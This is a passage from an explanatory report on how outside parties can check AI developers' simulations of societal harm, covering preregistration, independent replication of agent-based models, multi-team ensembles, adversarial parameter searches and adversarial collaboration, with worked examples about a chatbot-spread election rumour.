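Pawel and colleagues answer that a team can run a pilot, disclose it, and register a revised, dated version of the protocol. The team may change anything while it builds the simulation, but it then freezes and registers the code, prompts and parameters, and treats only later results as confirmatory. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposal for reporting AI evaluations, also puts registration after development and before the run.

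I think this answers the objection, but freezing alone doesn't solve the run-first problem. A team that has watched the total fall to 8% while building the model will see 8% again after the freeze, so the confirmatory run has to contain something new. The team can also avoid seeing the answer too early by building the model on an old rumour in another country, or by using a placeholder for the persuasion rate and inserting the real value only after the freeze.

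The team will also find mistakes after the freeze. It should correct them, enter them in the log and report the results from before and after the correction. A sensible protocol would set in advance how much time the team will spend looking for mistakes, whatever the first result.

### What existing templates cover

A team that wants to preregister a simulation can use ADEMP-PreReg, a template from Siepe, Bartoš and colleagues' *Simulation Studies for Methodological Research in Psychology* (2024), which also reviewed 321 articles from three journals to judge the quality of typical simulation studies. ADEMP stands for aims, data-generating mechanism, estimands (the quantities to estimate), methods, and performance measures. According to the University of Marburg's *New Preprint on Simulation Studies in Psychology* (2023), the template comes with formulas for the number of repetitions needed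 to reach a desired precision. The copy on Overleaf, a site for writing scientific documents, advises users to upload the finished protocol to a public archive, which gives it a date.

The template is for simulations that test statistical methods, so it would need changes for the chatbot simulation. The first three headings easily become the question, the rules of the simulated country and the share of believers. "Methods" could become the safeguards that the company wants to compare. Performance measures are harder to adapt because they usually describe how close each method comes to the truth, and nobody knows the truth about the country. None of the five headings covers a decision rule or a worst plausible scenario, so a developer would have to add both.

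Drug regulators have gone further, because companies already use models as evidence for decisions. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which aligns drug regulators' rules worldwide, adopted the final version of its M15 guideline on 29 January 2026 (ICH, *General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development*, 2026). The European Medicines Agency's *ICH M15 Guideline on general principles for model-informed drug development* (2026) gives 23 January as its own committee's final adoption date. The American version, FDA's *M15 General Principles for Model-Informed Drug Development* (2026), followed in June as nonbinding guidance and explicitly covers agent-based models.

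M15 recommends that a company write a *model analysis plan* for each analysis, covering the objectives, data and methods, how the company will evaluate the model, and the technical criteria that the model and its results must meet. If the company departs from the plan, it should justify the change in its report and attach the original plan. The guideline also encourages tests against independent data and notes that some uses require them. Companies can discuss the criteria with the regulator at the planning stage, which is close to having the plan reviewed before any simulation is run.

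The plan is weaker than full preregistration because it is optional and the company doesn't have to deposit it with anyone before the analysis. For the FDA, pre-defining an analysis means "documentation prior to accessing the data or performing the analysis", depending on the context. The order of events is fairly easy to check when a model draws on a new clinical trial, because the data arrive on a known date. But if a simulation relies on published numbers, only the company knows when it first performed the analysis.

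### Whether preregistration changes results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large heart-medicine trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. All of the later trials had registered their main outcome with a public registry before publication, and none of the earlier ones had.

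Kaplan and Irvin also found that 12 of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on some heart-related measure other than the main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, 12 to 14 of the trials, or about half, could have claimed success. This is the best evidence in the study because it suggests why fewer of the later trials reported success.

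The comparison over time is less secure. Registration began for every trial at the same time, so its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Kaplan and Irvin say they can't show cause. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials had received their first funding before 2000, so many probably registered after they were under way.

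*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel and colleagues, 2021) compared ordinary psychology articles with registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone knows the results. The study took the first hypothesis from each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary articles. The results supported the hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary articles. The gap is large, but registered reports combine a recorded plan, outside criticism of it and a promise of publication, and the comparison can't show which of these matters most. Researchers also choose the format themselves, perhaps more often for ideas they doubt, which could explain part of the gap.

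*Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?* (Brodeur, Cook and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to separating studies with a real plan from those that were only registered. Its sample is 15,992 test results from 314 articles about randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Of those articles, 83 were counted as preregistered, and 44 of the 83 had a detailed analysis plan.

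One of their tests compares the number of results just above and just below the conventional limit for statistical significance. The two numbers should be about equal if nobody nudges results over the limit. Registration alone made no detectable difference to this balance. Among registered trials, the share of results just above the 5% limit was about 10 percentage points lower for those with a plan than for those without one, but there was no difference at the looser 10% limit. The researchers also estimated how much more likely significant results were to be published than insignificant ones.

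| Trials | How many times likelier a significant result was to be published |
|---|---|
| Not preregistered | 1.67 |
| Preregistered | 1.65 |
| Preregistered without a plan | 2.09 |
| Preregistered with a plan | 1.38 |

Part of the contrast between registered trials with and without a plan arises because those without one look worse than unregistered trials. The difference near the 5% limit was no longer significant when trials that had a plan were compared with unregistered trials, so the contrast isn't enough to conclude that plans work and registration alone doesn't. Brodeur and colleagues describe their analysis of plans as exploratory and warn that the link might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, since the researchers who now write them voluntarily may be more careful.

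About a third of the results in the study's preregistered articles concerned outcomes that the registration hadn't mentioned. Some registrations named an outcome as vague as "health outcomes" instead of something precise, such as the number of people who had a cardiac arrest. The study counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began. A chatbot company that registered an outcome as vague as "effects on public opinion" halfway through its simulation runs would be following common practice in these trials.

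Evidence is mixed on whether registration reduces bias among sponsors, whose position is most like a developer's. Brodeur and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Oostrom in which registration requirements for drug trials reduced sponsorship bias. In cancer research, however, *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials were as likely as unregistered ones to favour the new drug, even after adjusting for industry funding.

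None of these studies is about simulations, and Pawel and colleagues doubt that the benefits carry over fully, because of the run-first problem. Most of the evidence for preregistration is also a drop in positive results. AI developers usually hope to find no harm, so a similar study of safety simulations would have to check whether preregistration leads to more findings of harm.

### AI developers so far

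No AI developer or government AI institute is known to have preregistered a simulation of society. The closest case is OpenAI's preregistered forecast of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave after release. OpenAI couldn't have learned the result by trying out its method beforehand, because the result depended on conversations that hadn't happened yet. A forecast of national opinion has the same safeguard only if someone measures opinion afterwards.

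Outside review of protocols is also at an early stage. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one developer 25% for outside vetting of its evaluation protocols. The developer seeks outside input only when it considers this appropriate. The assessment recommends making the input compulsory, naming the organisations involved, and having them judge whether the methods are sound, not just supply information.

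## Independent replication

Preregistration commits a team to a plan, but the plan can still contain a programming mistake or a persuasion rate that favors the result the team wants. Outsiders are more likely to find these problems if they repeat the work themselves. Researchers use *replication* to mean several ways of repeating work, so a company could truthfully announce that others had replicated its result when they had only rerun its program.

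### Four ways to repeat a result

To check the company's estimate that the rumour about postal votes reaches 8% of adults, outsiders could rerun its code or write their own program from its published description. They could also answer the same question with a different model, using their own data and parameters, or wait until after the release and measure how many people believe the rumour.

| What outsiders do | Errors they can catch | Errors they will probably miss |
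|---|---|---|
| Run the same code | Invented results, copying mistakes, missing settings | Mistakes in the code, slanted parameters |
| Rebuild the model from its description | Programming mistakes, unreported choices that change the result | Slanted parameters that the description includes |
| Use a different model | Dependence on one team's parameters or rules | Mistakes that both teams make |
| Compare the prediction with later events | Mistakes that every team makes | Mistakes about scenarios that never happen |

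If a developer tuned its code to produce a result, anyone who reruns that code will get the same result. Rewriting the program from scratch has the same limit, because any correct program for the spread model gives about 8% at the company's persuasion rate of 2.6%. The code is still useful if outsiders change the inputs, as researchers did with CovidSim. But they would have to choose a persuasion rate from the evidence themselves, because running the code can't establish which rate is right.

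### What rebuilding has found

Rebuilding a model has turned up choices that the original modellers didn't think worth mentioning. In *Aligning Simulation Models*, Axtell, Axelrod and colleagues (1996) tried to reproduce Axelrod's model of how cultures spread. The model is a grid of villages, each with a few cultural traits. Villages copy traits from their neighbours, more often when they already have more in common. Axelrod wanted to know whether separate cultures would survive. Two of his co-authors had a much larger program called Sugarscape, in which agents roam, eat, trade and fight. They turned off most of those behaviours and added Axelrod's copying rule, working from a draft of his paper instead of his code.

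The results were statistically indistinguishable in 11 of 12 comparisons. On the largest grid, however, Axelrod's program ended with an average of 16.25 cultural regions and the rebuilt one with 9.23. Axelrod's program picked a village at random for every step, so some villages acted twice before others had acted once, whereas Sugarscape gave each village one turn per round. The team had noticed this difference beforehand but judged it too small to matter. Once they adopted Axelrod's method, all 12 comparisons matched.

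In *Making Models Match* (2007), Wilensky and Rand also had trouble with the order of events when they rebuilt Axelrod and Hammond's model of ethnocentrism. In the original, 76% of agents ended up with a strategy of helping only their own group, compared with 69% in the first rebuilt version. The rebuilt program let new arrivals reproduce before they had dealt with their neighbours instead of afterwards, and it always gave the same agents the first chance to reproduce. A student who compared the two programs had also mistaken a count of cooperative agents for a count of cooperative acts. After several corrections, two of the three main measures matched. The third, cooperation, was still slightly too high, at 77% instead of 74%, but the main finding, that favouring one's own group spreads easily, held in every version.

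Other findings have held up less well. In *Replication, Replication and Replication*, Edmonds and Hales (2003) examined a model that Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod had published in *Nature* in 2001. Each agent has a tag, a number between 0 and 1, and helps others whose tags are close enough to its own. Successful agents have more offspring. Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod concluded that helping those with similar tags can sustain cooperation even if nobody returns favours.

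Edmonds and Hales built two independent versions of a published model. When each agent had two chances to help per generation, agents helped 42.6% of the time in both versions, but only 4.3% of the time in the published results. The difference came from how ties were handled. The article described giving an offspring to whichever of two agents had the higher score, but didn't specify what happened if the scores were equal. Settling ties at random gave 42.6%, and always favouring the agent whose turn it was gave 4.4%. With three or more chances to help, the tie rule hardly mattered and all the versions gave similar results.

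Edmonds and Hales found the more serious problem when they experimented with their own versions. With three chances to help, adding a tiny random change to each tag at reproduction cut the helping rate from 74% to 4%. Cooperation had depended on exact copies helping each other, which the rules forced them to do. They therefore narrowed the conclusion to compulsory help between agents with identical tags, in groups that can copy themselves exactly. Rerunning the original program would only have confirmed the 4.3%.

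A longer run was enough to reverse another of Axelrod's results. In his 1986 model, 20 agents can punish cheats, and can also punish anyone who lets a cheat go unpunished. A norm against cheating took hold in all five of his runs, which lasted 100 generations each. Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt the model and ran it 1,000 times for up to a million generations. The norm was almost always in place after 100 generations, but it usually collapsed later. It collapsed much sooner when they cut to a tenth both the points that non-punishers lost when punished and the points that agents lost by punishing them. They point out that nobody had the computing power for this in 1986, and that the model doesn't specify how long a generation lasts in real life. A company that simulates only the first six months of a rumour doesn't have that excuse, because its model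 does specify how much real time each step represents.

Nothing in these cases suggests that anyone slanted a model. They are also a narrow sample, because Axelrod built or helped to build all four originals and worked with two of the teams that rebuilt them. His models were simple and famous, whereas a commercial simulation with hundreds of settings probably has more unreported choices of this kind and fewer people willing to look for them.

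### When two results count as the same

Simulations involve chance, so a rebuilt model rarely gives the same numbers. Axtell and colleagues distinguish three standards. *Numerical identity* means the same figures, *distributional equivalence* means statistically indistinguishable results, and *relational equivalence* means the same pattern, for instance that fewer people believe the rumour as fact-checking increases. Two models could meet the relational standard even if one predicts that 8% of adults will believe the rumour and the other predicts 31%. That might be good enough for choosing between safeguards, but not for judging whether belief will stay under a 10% limit.

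The distributional standard is easy to abuse. Suppose one simulated town averages 8% believers, a rebuilt version averages 12%, and runs of each have a standard deviation of 6 points. With five runs each, the difference has a standard error of 6 × √(2/5), or about 3.8 points, so the 4-point gap isn't statistically significant and the company can announce a successful replication. With 100 runs each, the standard error is 0.85 points and the same gap is clearly significant. Axtell and colleagues noticed that small samples make the usual test easier to pass. They suggest reversing it, so that replicators must show that the two models differ by no more than a stated amount.

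Replicators can also stop revising too soon, once their results match the original's. Wilensky and Rand knew the numbers they were trying to match and revised their program until its results came close. This helped show which details mattered, but it makes the final agreement weak evidence that the original was right. They recommend writing a first version from the published description alone, because a replicator who sees the original code too early may copy its design choices without noticing. For a safety decision, replicators could also deposit that version's results with a third party before opening the company's code.

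### Why AI developers' simulations are hard to repeat

Axtell and colleagues needed about 60 hours to replicate an easy model, even with its author present. Wilensky and Rand think replicators usually need the source code, and that even the complete code may not be enough because results can depend on the software it runs on. When a language model simulates the public, most of that software is the language model, which many developers keep secret.

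The problem gets worse when a developer retires a model. Ye and colleagues published the code and data for their experiments on persona formats, but repeating the GPT-5.2 runs also requires access to GPT-5.2, and only OpenAI decides how long to offer it. They also tested DeepSeek V3.2, an *open-weight* model, meaning anyone can download and keep a copy. Researchers with enough hardware can repeat those runs for as long as they like.

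Outsiders also lack data on how people use the chatbot. The spread model's total depends heavily on how many adults the chatbot persuades directly. To estimate that number, a modeller needs to know how many people discuss politics with the chatbot and for how long. The company can look this up, but it has a commercial reason not to publish the conversations, and also a good reason, which is to protect its users' privacy.

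Computing costs are a minor obstacle to a basic check but a major one to a thorough check. Suppose 1,000 simulated adults each act once in each of 15 rounds, every action uses 2,000 tokens (word fragments, the unit in which companies bill for language models), and a million tokens cost a dollar. One run then costs $30, and 30 runs cost $900. But the 7,500 runs in the preregistered protocol would cost $225,000 with a language-model population, and 30 runs of each of the 2,187 configurations would cost nearly $2 million. The developer pays only what it costs to run its own machines, so it can search for a convenient configuration more cheaply than anyone else can check for one.

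Several remedies would help, though none of them solves the whole problem.

Outsiders can substitute an open-weight model for the secret one without asking for permission, but they are then running a different study from the company's. If the substitute gives 20% where the company reported 8%, the company may have chosen a flattering configuration, or the two models may behave differently, as GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek did when their personas changed from prose to bullets. The company could remove most of this ambiguity by including an open-weight model in its study. Outsiders could then repeat that part exactly, and would know from the company's report how far the two models differed.

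To deal with model retirement, the company could archive the exact version that simulated the public, either by promising to keep it for, say, ten years or by depositing a copy with a third party. Storage is cheap, but a deposited copy adds to the risk of theft, and an archive that only the company can open is of little use to its critics. Archiving therefore needs to include secure access, in which approved researchers run their own tests on the company's machines and take away only the results. The same arrangement could cover usage data. However, the company may see every test and can withdraw its permission, which gives researchers a reason to soften their criticism. Access would be much more useful if someone else chose the researchers and the company had no veto over publication.

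Public money could pay for the computing and the many hours of work. It would also reduce the company's influence over whoever does the checking, although governments can have an interest in the answer too, as the rail forecasts showed. But researchers may still not do the work if it doesn't help their careers. In 1996, Axtell and colleagues suggested that journals and funding bodies give researchers substantial credit for such comparisons. In 2007, Wilensky and Rand found that most agent-based models, apart from a few classics, had still not been replicated by anyone but their original developers.

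### Many teams, one question

Outsiders need much less from the company if they use their own models to answer the company's question. Britain's financial regulator did something similar when it gave several banks the same hypothetical loans to assess. If several teams work separately, the differences between their answers also give some idea of how much the results depend on the modeller.

Researchers' conclusions can differ widely even when they all have the same data. In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (Aczel, Szaszi and Clelland, 2026), 457 researchers re-analysed the data behind 100 published claims, with at least five working on each. Of the 504 new analyses, 74% reached the original conclusion, 24% found no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% found the opposite. The re-analysts all agreed with the original conclusion for only 34 of the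 100 claims.

Agreement was weaker on the size of the effects. Only about a third of the new estimates came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original, and 57% came within 0.2. The new estimates also tended to be smaller, averaging 0.49 standard deviations against 0.73 in the original studies. Aczel and colleagues say this could mean that the original authors leaned towards large effects, that the re-analysts leaned towards small ones, or both. Analysts who rated their own expertise highly were no closer to the original results than the rest.

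Simulation teams would probably disagree more than this, because they have to choose parameters and rules as well as a method of analysis. The re-analysts had also seen the original studies, which may have biased some of them towards the published answer.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub went further by producing simulations that researchers could later compare with events. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) assesses 14 rounds of projections from 2021 and 2022. In nearly every round, the organisers consulted health officials and defined four scenarios, for example by combining high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant. Four to nine teams then each used their own model to project cases, hospital admissions and deaths. According to *Projected resurgence of COVID-19 in the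 United States in July—December 2021*, which covers a single round, these models differed substantially in structure and design.

Each team gave ranges that should have contained the real figure 95% of the time if the scenario came true. Howerton and colleagues checked this in the weeks when a scenario was reasonably close to reality. For weekly cases, the typical model's ranges contained the real figure only 40% of the time, and the middle half of the models scored between 31% and 49%, so a government that relied on one team would usually have been far too confident. The projection that combined the models scored 79%. It was also among the three best projections in 39 of 42 comparisons, and performed well more consistently than any single model.

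The hub combined the projections by averaging the teams' probabilities rather than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one team expects the rumour to reach 5–10% of adults and another expects 20–30%. Averaging their probabilities keeps both possibilities open and puts the chance of exceeding the company's 10% limit at about one half. Averaging the ends of the ranges would give about 12–20%, which neither team expects. Averaging probabilities widens the range only where the teams disagree, so the rise from 40% to 79% indicates how much they disagreed.

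From the fourth round, the hub also dropped the highest and lowest values before averaging. This reduces the influence of a single slanted team, whether it works for the company or for a group that wants the chatbot banned. Howerton and colleagues found that this method worked better than the two alternatives they tried. It is riskier for a rare disaster, because the hub may drop the estimate from the only team that sees the danger.

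An exercise of this kind could fit into a release schedule, since the hub took an average of five weeks to go from finished scenarios to published projections.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

The hub's teams shared its main failure. In 7 of the 14 rounds, a variant that the scenarios hadn't anticipated became dominant, on average 22 weeks into the projection. All the teams had been given the same scenarios, so combining their models couldn't correct the error. When Howerton and colleagues scored the models, they left out the weeks after such a variant took over. That is fair to the modellers, but the officials who used the projections still had to deal with those weeks. A company could excuse almost any failed forecast by saying afterwards that its scenario hadn't come true, so it should state in advance which events would count as a departure from the scenario.

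Shared mistakes also make agreement look more impressive than it is. If k teams have equally large errors and the correlation between any two of them is ρ, the average of their estimates is only as accurate as the average of

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent teams. For nine teams and a correlation of 0.5, that is 1.8 teams, and no number of extra teams can raise it above 2. Suppose each team's error has a standard deviation of 3 points and the correlation is 0.9. The nine estimates will then typically lie within about a point of their average, while the average itself is typically off by almost 3 points. Anyone who took the small spread as a margin of error would be badly misled.

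A correlation that high is plausible if every team uses the same language model to simulate the public. Nine teams could write their own code and still all find that strategic agents refuse to cooperate, because they all gave GPT-5.2 its persona as a bullet list. Results may correlate even without shared software. Edmonds and Hales's two versions both gave 42.6% instead of the published 4.3%, most likely because both filled the gap in the description in the same way.

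So agreement between teams is evidence only to the extent that their assumptions differ. The organisers can create some of those differences by requiring language models from several companies and at least one rule-based model, and by letting each team choose its own scenarios and evidence on persuasion. The teams will still share some assumptions, because language models are trained on much of the same text and all the teams may have to rely on the same few experiments with paid volunteers.

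Disagreement is easier to interpret. If eight teams get 8% and a ninth gets 31% from equally defensible inputs, the company can no longer present 8% as what the evidence shows, even if nobody yet knows who is right. Nor can a campaign group present 64% that way if others can reproduce it only by assuming a persuasion rate of 4%.

Replication is also open to motivated use. Wilensky and Rand mention the sociologist Collins, who argued in 1985 that scientists had mostly used it to discredit radical experiments. A company has an incentive to pay for a replication of the campaigners' 64%, as the campaigners do for the company's 8%. Both replications could be sound, but if each side publishes only the failures, readers won't learn which models were replicated successfully.

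## Adversarial review

An adversarial reviewer looks for a realistic way to make the company's result fail, while a replicator checks whether the result can be reproduced. The adversarial reviewer needs a working copy of the model and a plausible range for each input. The reviewer then searches for the smallest change that reverses the conclusion and reports how plausible that change is.

### The smallest change that reverses the conclusion

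Suppose the company counted 20 conversions in 1,000 contacts, set the persuasion rate p at 2%, and concluded that the rumour about postal votes would die out. The study's margin of error puts p between about 1.1% and 2.9%. Contact diaries suggest 7 to 13 contacts a week, and a survey suggests that believers talk about a rumour for 3 to 5 weeks.

Raising p from 2% to 3% reverses the decision, because the rumour then reaches about 31% of adults instead of almost none. But 3% lies just outside the study's range, so the company could dismiss it. The reviewer therefore looks for the smallest change that breaks the 10% limit.

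| What the reviewer changes | Value at which the total passes 10% | How it compares with the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion rate | 2.63% instead of 2% | Inside the study's range |
| Contacts a week | 13.2 instead of 10 | Just outside the diaries' range |
| Weeks of talking | 5.3 instead of 4 | Outside the survey's range |
| All three together | 2.2%, 11 contacts and 4.4 weeks | Well inside all three ranges |

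On the study's evidence alone, the chance that p is 2.63% or more is a little under one in ten. Raising any one input by 10% increases the reproduction number R from 0.8 to 0.88, and the rumour still dies out. Raising all three by 10% multiplies R by 1.1³, or about 1.33, which takes it to 1.06, and the rumour reaches about 12% of adults. If the figures for contacts and weeks have standard errors of 10% and 15%, the chance that the three errors together break the limit is roughly one in six. An analyst who tested the inputs one at a time would have found the problem with p but missed the combined effect.

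The same search also applies to an alarming claim. A campaign group that sets p at 4% gets a total of 64%, but cutting each of the three inputs by about 13% brings the total down to the limit.

### Letting an optimiser search

A reviewer can find these reversals by hand when a model has three inputs. For models too big to search by hand, Miller (1998), in *Active Nonlinear Tests (ANTs) of Complex Simulation Models*, automated the search with an optimiser, a program that adjusts inputs to make some score as high as possible. Modellers often use optimisers to fit a model to data, but Miller used one to "break" a model's implications.

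Miller's paper lists genetic algorithms among its methods. These algorithms imitate breeding and could be used in a review.

1. The program creates, say, 50 sets of input values at random within the permitted ranges.
2. It runs the model with each set and scores the set by how far the result moves against the conclusion.
3. It discards the sets with the lowest scores and makes new ones by mixing values from two successful sets and altering a few of them slightly.
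4. It repeats the second and third steps until the scores stop improving.

Miller tested the approach on World3, the model behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. American Scientist's *Computation and the Human Predicament* (2012) describes World3 as a set of about 150 equations linking population, agriculture, industry, resources and pollution from 1900 to 2100. The modellers had to supply more than 400 constants, table entries and starting values. In the standard run, the world exhausts its non-renewable resources by the middle of this century, and industry, food and population then fall steeply. If the starting resources are doubled, pollution causes a collapse instead.

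Trying every combination of 400 inputs is impossible, because even a high and a low value for each give 2⁴⁰⁰ combinations. Testing the inputs one at a time takes only 800 runs but misses any effect that depends on two of them changing together. Miller used an automatic search to find small but powerful non-linear effects that such tests can miss, and presented them as possible weaknesses in the original model. This is good evidence that an automatic search can find weak points in a large model. It doesn't show that the world is safe from collapse, because a weak point only identifies which equations and data modellers should examine next.

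A reviewer who uses an optimiser on a social simulation has to choose the score carefully. In the spread model, a thousand initial believers lead to a total of about 1,700 when p is 1% and 5,000 when p is 2%. In a country of fifty million, both round to 0%, so an optimiser that scored parameter sets by the rounded share of believers would register no progress and could stop well before the tipping point. Scoring by R avoids this. Istrate (2021), in *Models we Can Trust*, calls such sudden changes phase transitions and wants modellers to state where a finding stops being true. Istrate also proposes a general theory of adversarial changes to social models, covering the network, the agents' behaviour and the order in which agents act. Even the order matters, since it made Axelrod's model of culture and its rebuilt version disagree.

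An optimiser can also select a result that is due to chance. Suppose a configuration averages 5% believers, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. The worst of 100 runs will then average about 12.5%, so if the optimiser selects the worst run, the configuration will seem to break the limit. The reviewer should rerun any apparent reversal many times with new random numbers before reporting it.

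The smallest change is harder to identify in a language-model population. We can measure an increase in p from 2% to 2.63%, but we have no similar measure for replacing prose with a bullet list, which transformed GPT-5.2's play in the Prisoner's Dilemma. *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (2025) recommends paraphrasing prompts and personas, changing the starting conditions, and varying settings such as temperature, and notes that researchers rarely carry out such checks. For changes in wording, a reviewer could show both versions to people who don't know the results and ask whether both describe the same person. If these readers agree that they do, the company can't easily defend a conclusion that holds for only one version.

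Finding no reversal is more reassuring the more thorough the search was. The reviewer should report how many configurations the program tried, and could first test the program on a copy of the model with a known weakness to see whether it finds the weakness.

### The objection that a determined critic can break any model

The company could object that critics can always find some combination of inputs that breaks a model, so a reversal proves nothing. World3's history gives this objection some support. *Validity and Robustness of System Dynamics Global Models* (Duplessix, 2021) reports that in 1976 Vermeulen and de Jongh proposed changing certain parameters by 10% to produce a qualitatively different outcome. Few people could claim to know any social parameter to within 10%.

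An adversarial search can also push every input in the same direction, which ordinary errors rarely do. Suppose a model has 100 inputs, and a typical error in each shifts the result by one point, up or down. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel out, and the result is typically off by √100 = 10 points. A critic who shifts the result by one point toward greater harm with each input moves it by 100 points, though each value is still reasonable.

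The rumour example has the same problem. With all three inputs at the top of their ranges, the rumour reaches 76% of adults. If each input has a 2.5% chance of really being above its range, and the errors are independent, the chance that all three are above their ranges is about one in 64,000.

The usual reply is that the two sides must agree on plausible ranges before the search. Otherwise, once they see the result at 2.63%, the company will say that value was never realistic and the critics will say it was. The arithmetic shows that they also have to agree on plausible combinations of values. They could, for example, limit the reviewer to results that have at least a one in twenty chance of being exceeded. In the model with 100 inputs, that would allow a shift of about 16 points instead of 100. They would also have to consider whether the errors are independent. If sociable people both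 meet more friends and talk about a rumour for longer, high values of those two inputs will tend to occur together.

The two sides should also agree on which conclusion they are disputing. Heath et al. (2019) examined how errors in World3's inputs affect its outputs. The population figures varied widely, with a normalised standard deviation of 0.43, but the trends remained predictable. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023), in *Recalibration of limits to growth*, adjusted the inputs of a 2005 version to match data on the world's development more closely, and still got growth followed by collapse. Critics can therefore easily show that World3's figures are unreliable, but the overall pattern held in both studies. The second study is limited as a test of that pattern, because data from a world that is still growing can't show whether the equations for the collapse are right.

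A company and its critics may never agree on a range for p, but the search is still useful because the value of p at which the conclusion reverses doesn't depend on anyone's range. With ten contacts a week and four weeks of talking, the company's conclusion holds only if p is below 2.63%. Readers can use that number whether they trust the campaigners' evidence or the company's, and a researcher can design a study to test whether p is above or below it.

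### Running every version of the model

Another way to avoid the argument about ranges is to run every defensible version of the model and publish all the results. Statisticians call this a *multiverse analysis*, and the specification curves that Crainic and colleagues drew for simulated political opinion are one form of it. In *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman consider it useful for criticising a finding or reflecting on one's own choices, but warn that it fails to persuade when people disagree about which versions to include.

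Their example is a dispute about whether technology harms teenagers. Orben and Przybylski analysed three data sets in a great many ways and concluded that the link between technology use and well-being was small. Twenge and colleagues doubted some of their choices, ran their own set of analyses on the same data, and found a substantial negative link between social media use and well-being among girls. Each side had published many analyses rather than one convenient result, but they now disagreed about which analyses to include.

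Twenge and colleagues had also narrowed the question to girls and social media. Rohrer and colleagues stress that a collection of analyses means little if the analyses answer different questions. They cite Auspurg, who re-examined a multiverse analysis that had reported widely varying results and found that much of the variation came from analyses that didn't fit the question once it was clear. A model that counts everyone who ends up believing the rumour will give a different total from one that counts only those who believe it because of the chatbot, even if both models are perfect. A critic who mixes the two can make the company's estimate look much less stable than it is.

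Counting results can also mislead. Suppose 60 of 100 configurations show the chatbot to be safe. If the company adds 900 more that differ only slightly from one of the safe ones, it can announce that 96% of 1,000 configurations agree. Readers would then mistake that share for the probability that the chatbot is safe. Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake an "illusion of probability", a term they take from a survey of such charts. The survey suggests instead treating a result as possible if any justified configuration produces it, even if few do.

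An adversarial reviewer works in a similar way, since one plausible reversal is enough to count against a claim that the limit will hold. Both approaches have the same weakness, because someone still has to decide whether a version is justified. The reviewer's practical advantage is that readers have to judge only the few changes that reverse the result, whereas Rohrer and colleagues point out that it may be impossible to criticise hundreds of analyses, each with its own faults.

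### Questioning the question

A reviewer who searches for reversals accepts the company's question. Under the 10% limit, a rumour that convinces 4.9 million of the fifty million adults counts as safe, and searching the parameters can't show whether it should. *Sensitivity auditing*, which the statistician Andrea Saltelli developed with several co-authors, also examines a model's purpose and framing.

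The sensitivity auditing checklist has seven rules. Reviewers look for mathematics that serves mainly to impress, unstated assumptions, and uncertainty that has been exaggerated or played down to suit an argument. Modellers should find their own sensitive assumptions before critics do, make the model transparent, and carry out a full sensitivity analysis. The remaining rule, "do the right sums", means checking that the model answers the question that matters to the people affected.

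For the chatbot, an auditor could ask who set the limit at 10% and who decided to measure belief instead of, say, how many people stay at home on election day. The auditor would also ask who benefits. Counting beliefs may suit the company if few of the people persuaded would tell a pollster that they believe the rumour, but it may suit the campaigners if most believers would vote anyway. Asking who benefits helps reviewers decide where to look, but the answer isn't evidence that a number is wrong, because the measure that suits a company can also be the best one.

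### Opponents who agree on a test

In an *adversarial collaboration*, people who disagree design a study together and state in advance which results would change their minds. Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to the usual exchange of hostile articles, in which each side finds fault with the other's experiment after seeing the result.

Suppose the company believes that p is 2% and the campaigners believe it is 4%. They agree to a study of 2,000 contacts, run by a neutral researcher. If at least 60 of the contacts persuade the listener, the company will revise its model; otherwise, the campaigners will revise theirs. The expected number is 40 if the company is right and 80 if the campaigners are, so whichever side is right has less than a 1% chance of losing through bad luck. Agreeing on what counts as a contact and as persuasion is the difficult part, but it is much easier before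 either side knows whom the answer will help.

The best-known adversarial collaboration on AI could not settle its question with a quick test. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, reported on 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20%, and the sceptical group, mostly forecasters with strong records, put it at 0.12%. The two groups spent weeks discussing each other's arguments and looking for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds.

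Neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was expected to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point. This is disappointing for anyone who hopes discussion will resolve such disputes, although it did establish that the two sides weren't simply misunderstanding each other. They were closer on a broader question about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years.

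The institute has since surveyed a larger panel. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expected date for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050 among experts and 2047 among the forecasters with strong records. The three-year difference is small, but the survey asked when such AI will arrive, while the 2024 groups disagreed mainly about what it would do.

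This method suits the chatbot dispute better than the dispute over catastrophe, because researchers can measure a persuasion rate within months. A claim about national opinion ten years from now would run into the same difficulty as the 2024 project.

### Who appoints, pays and admits the reviewer

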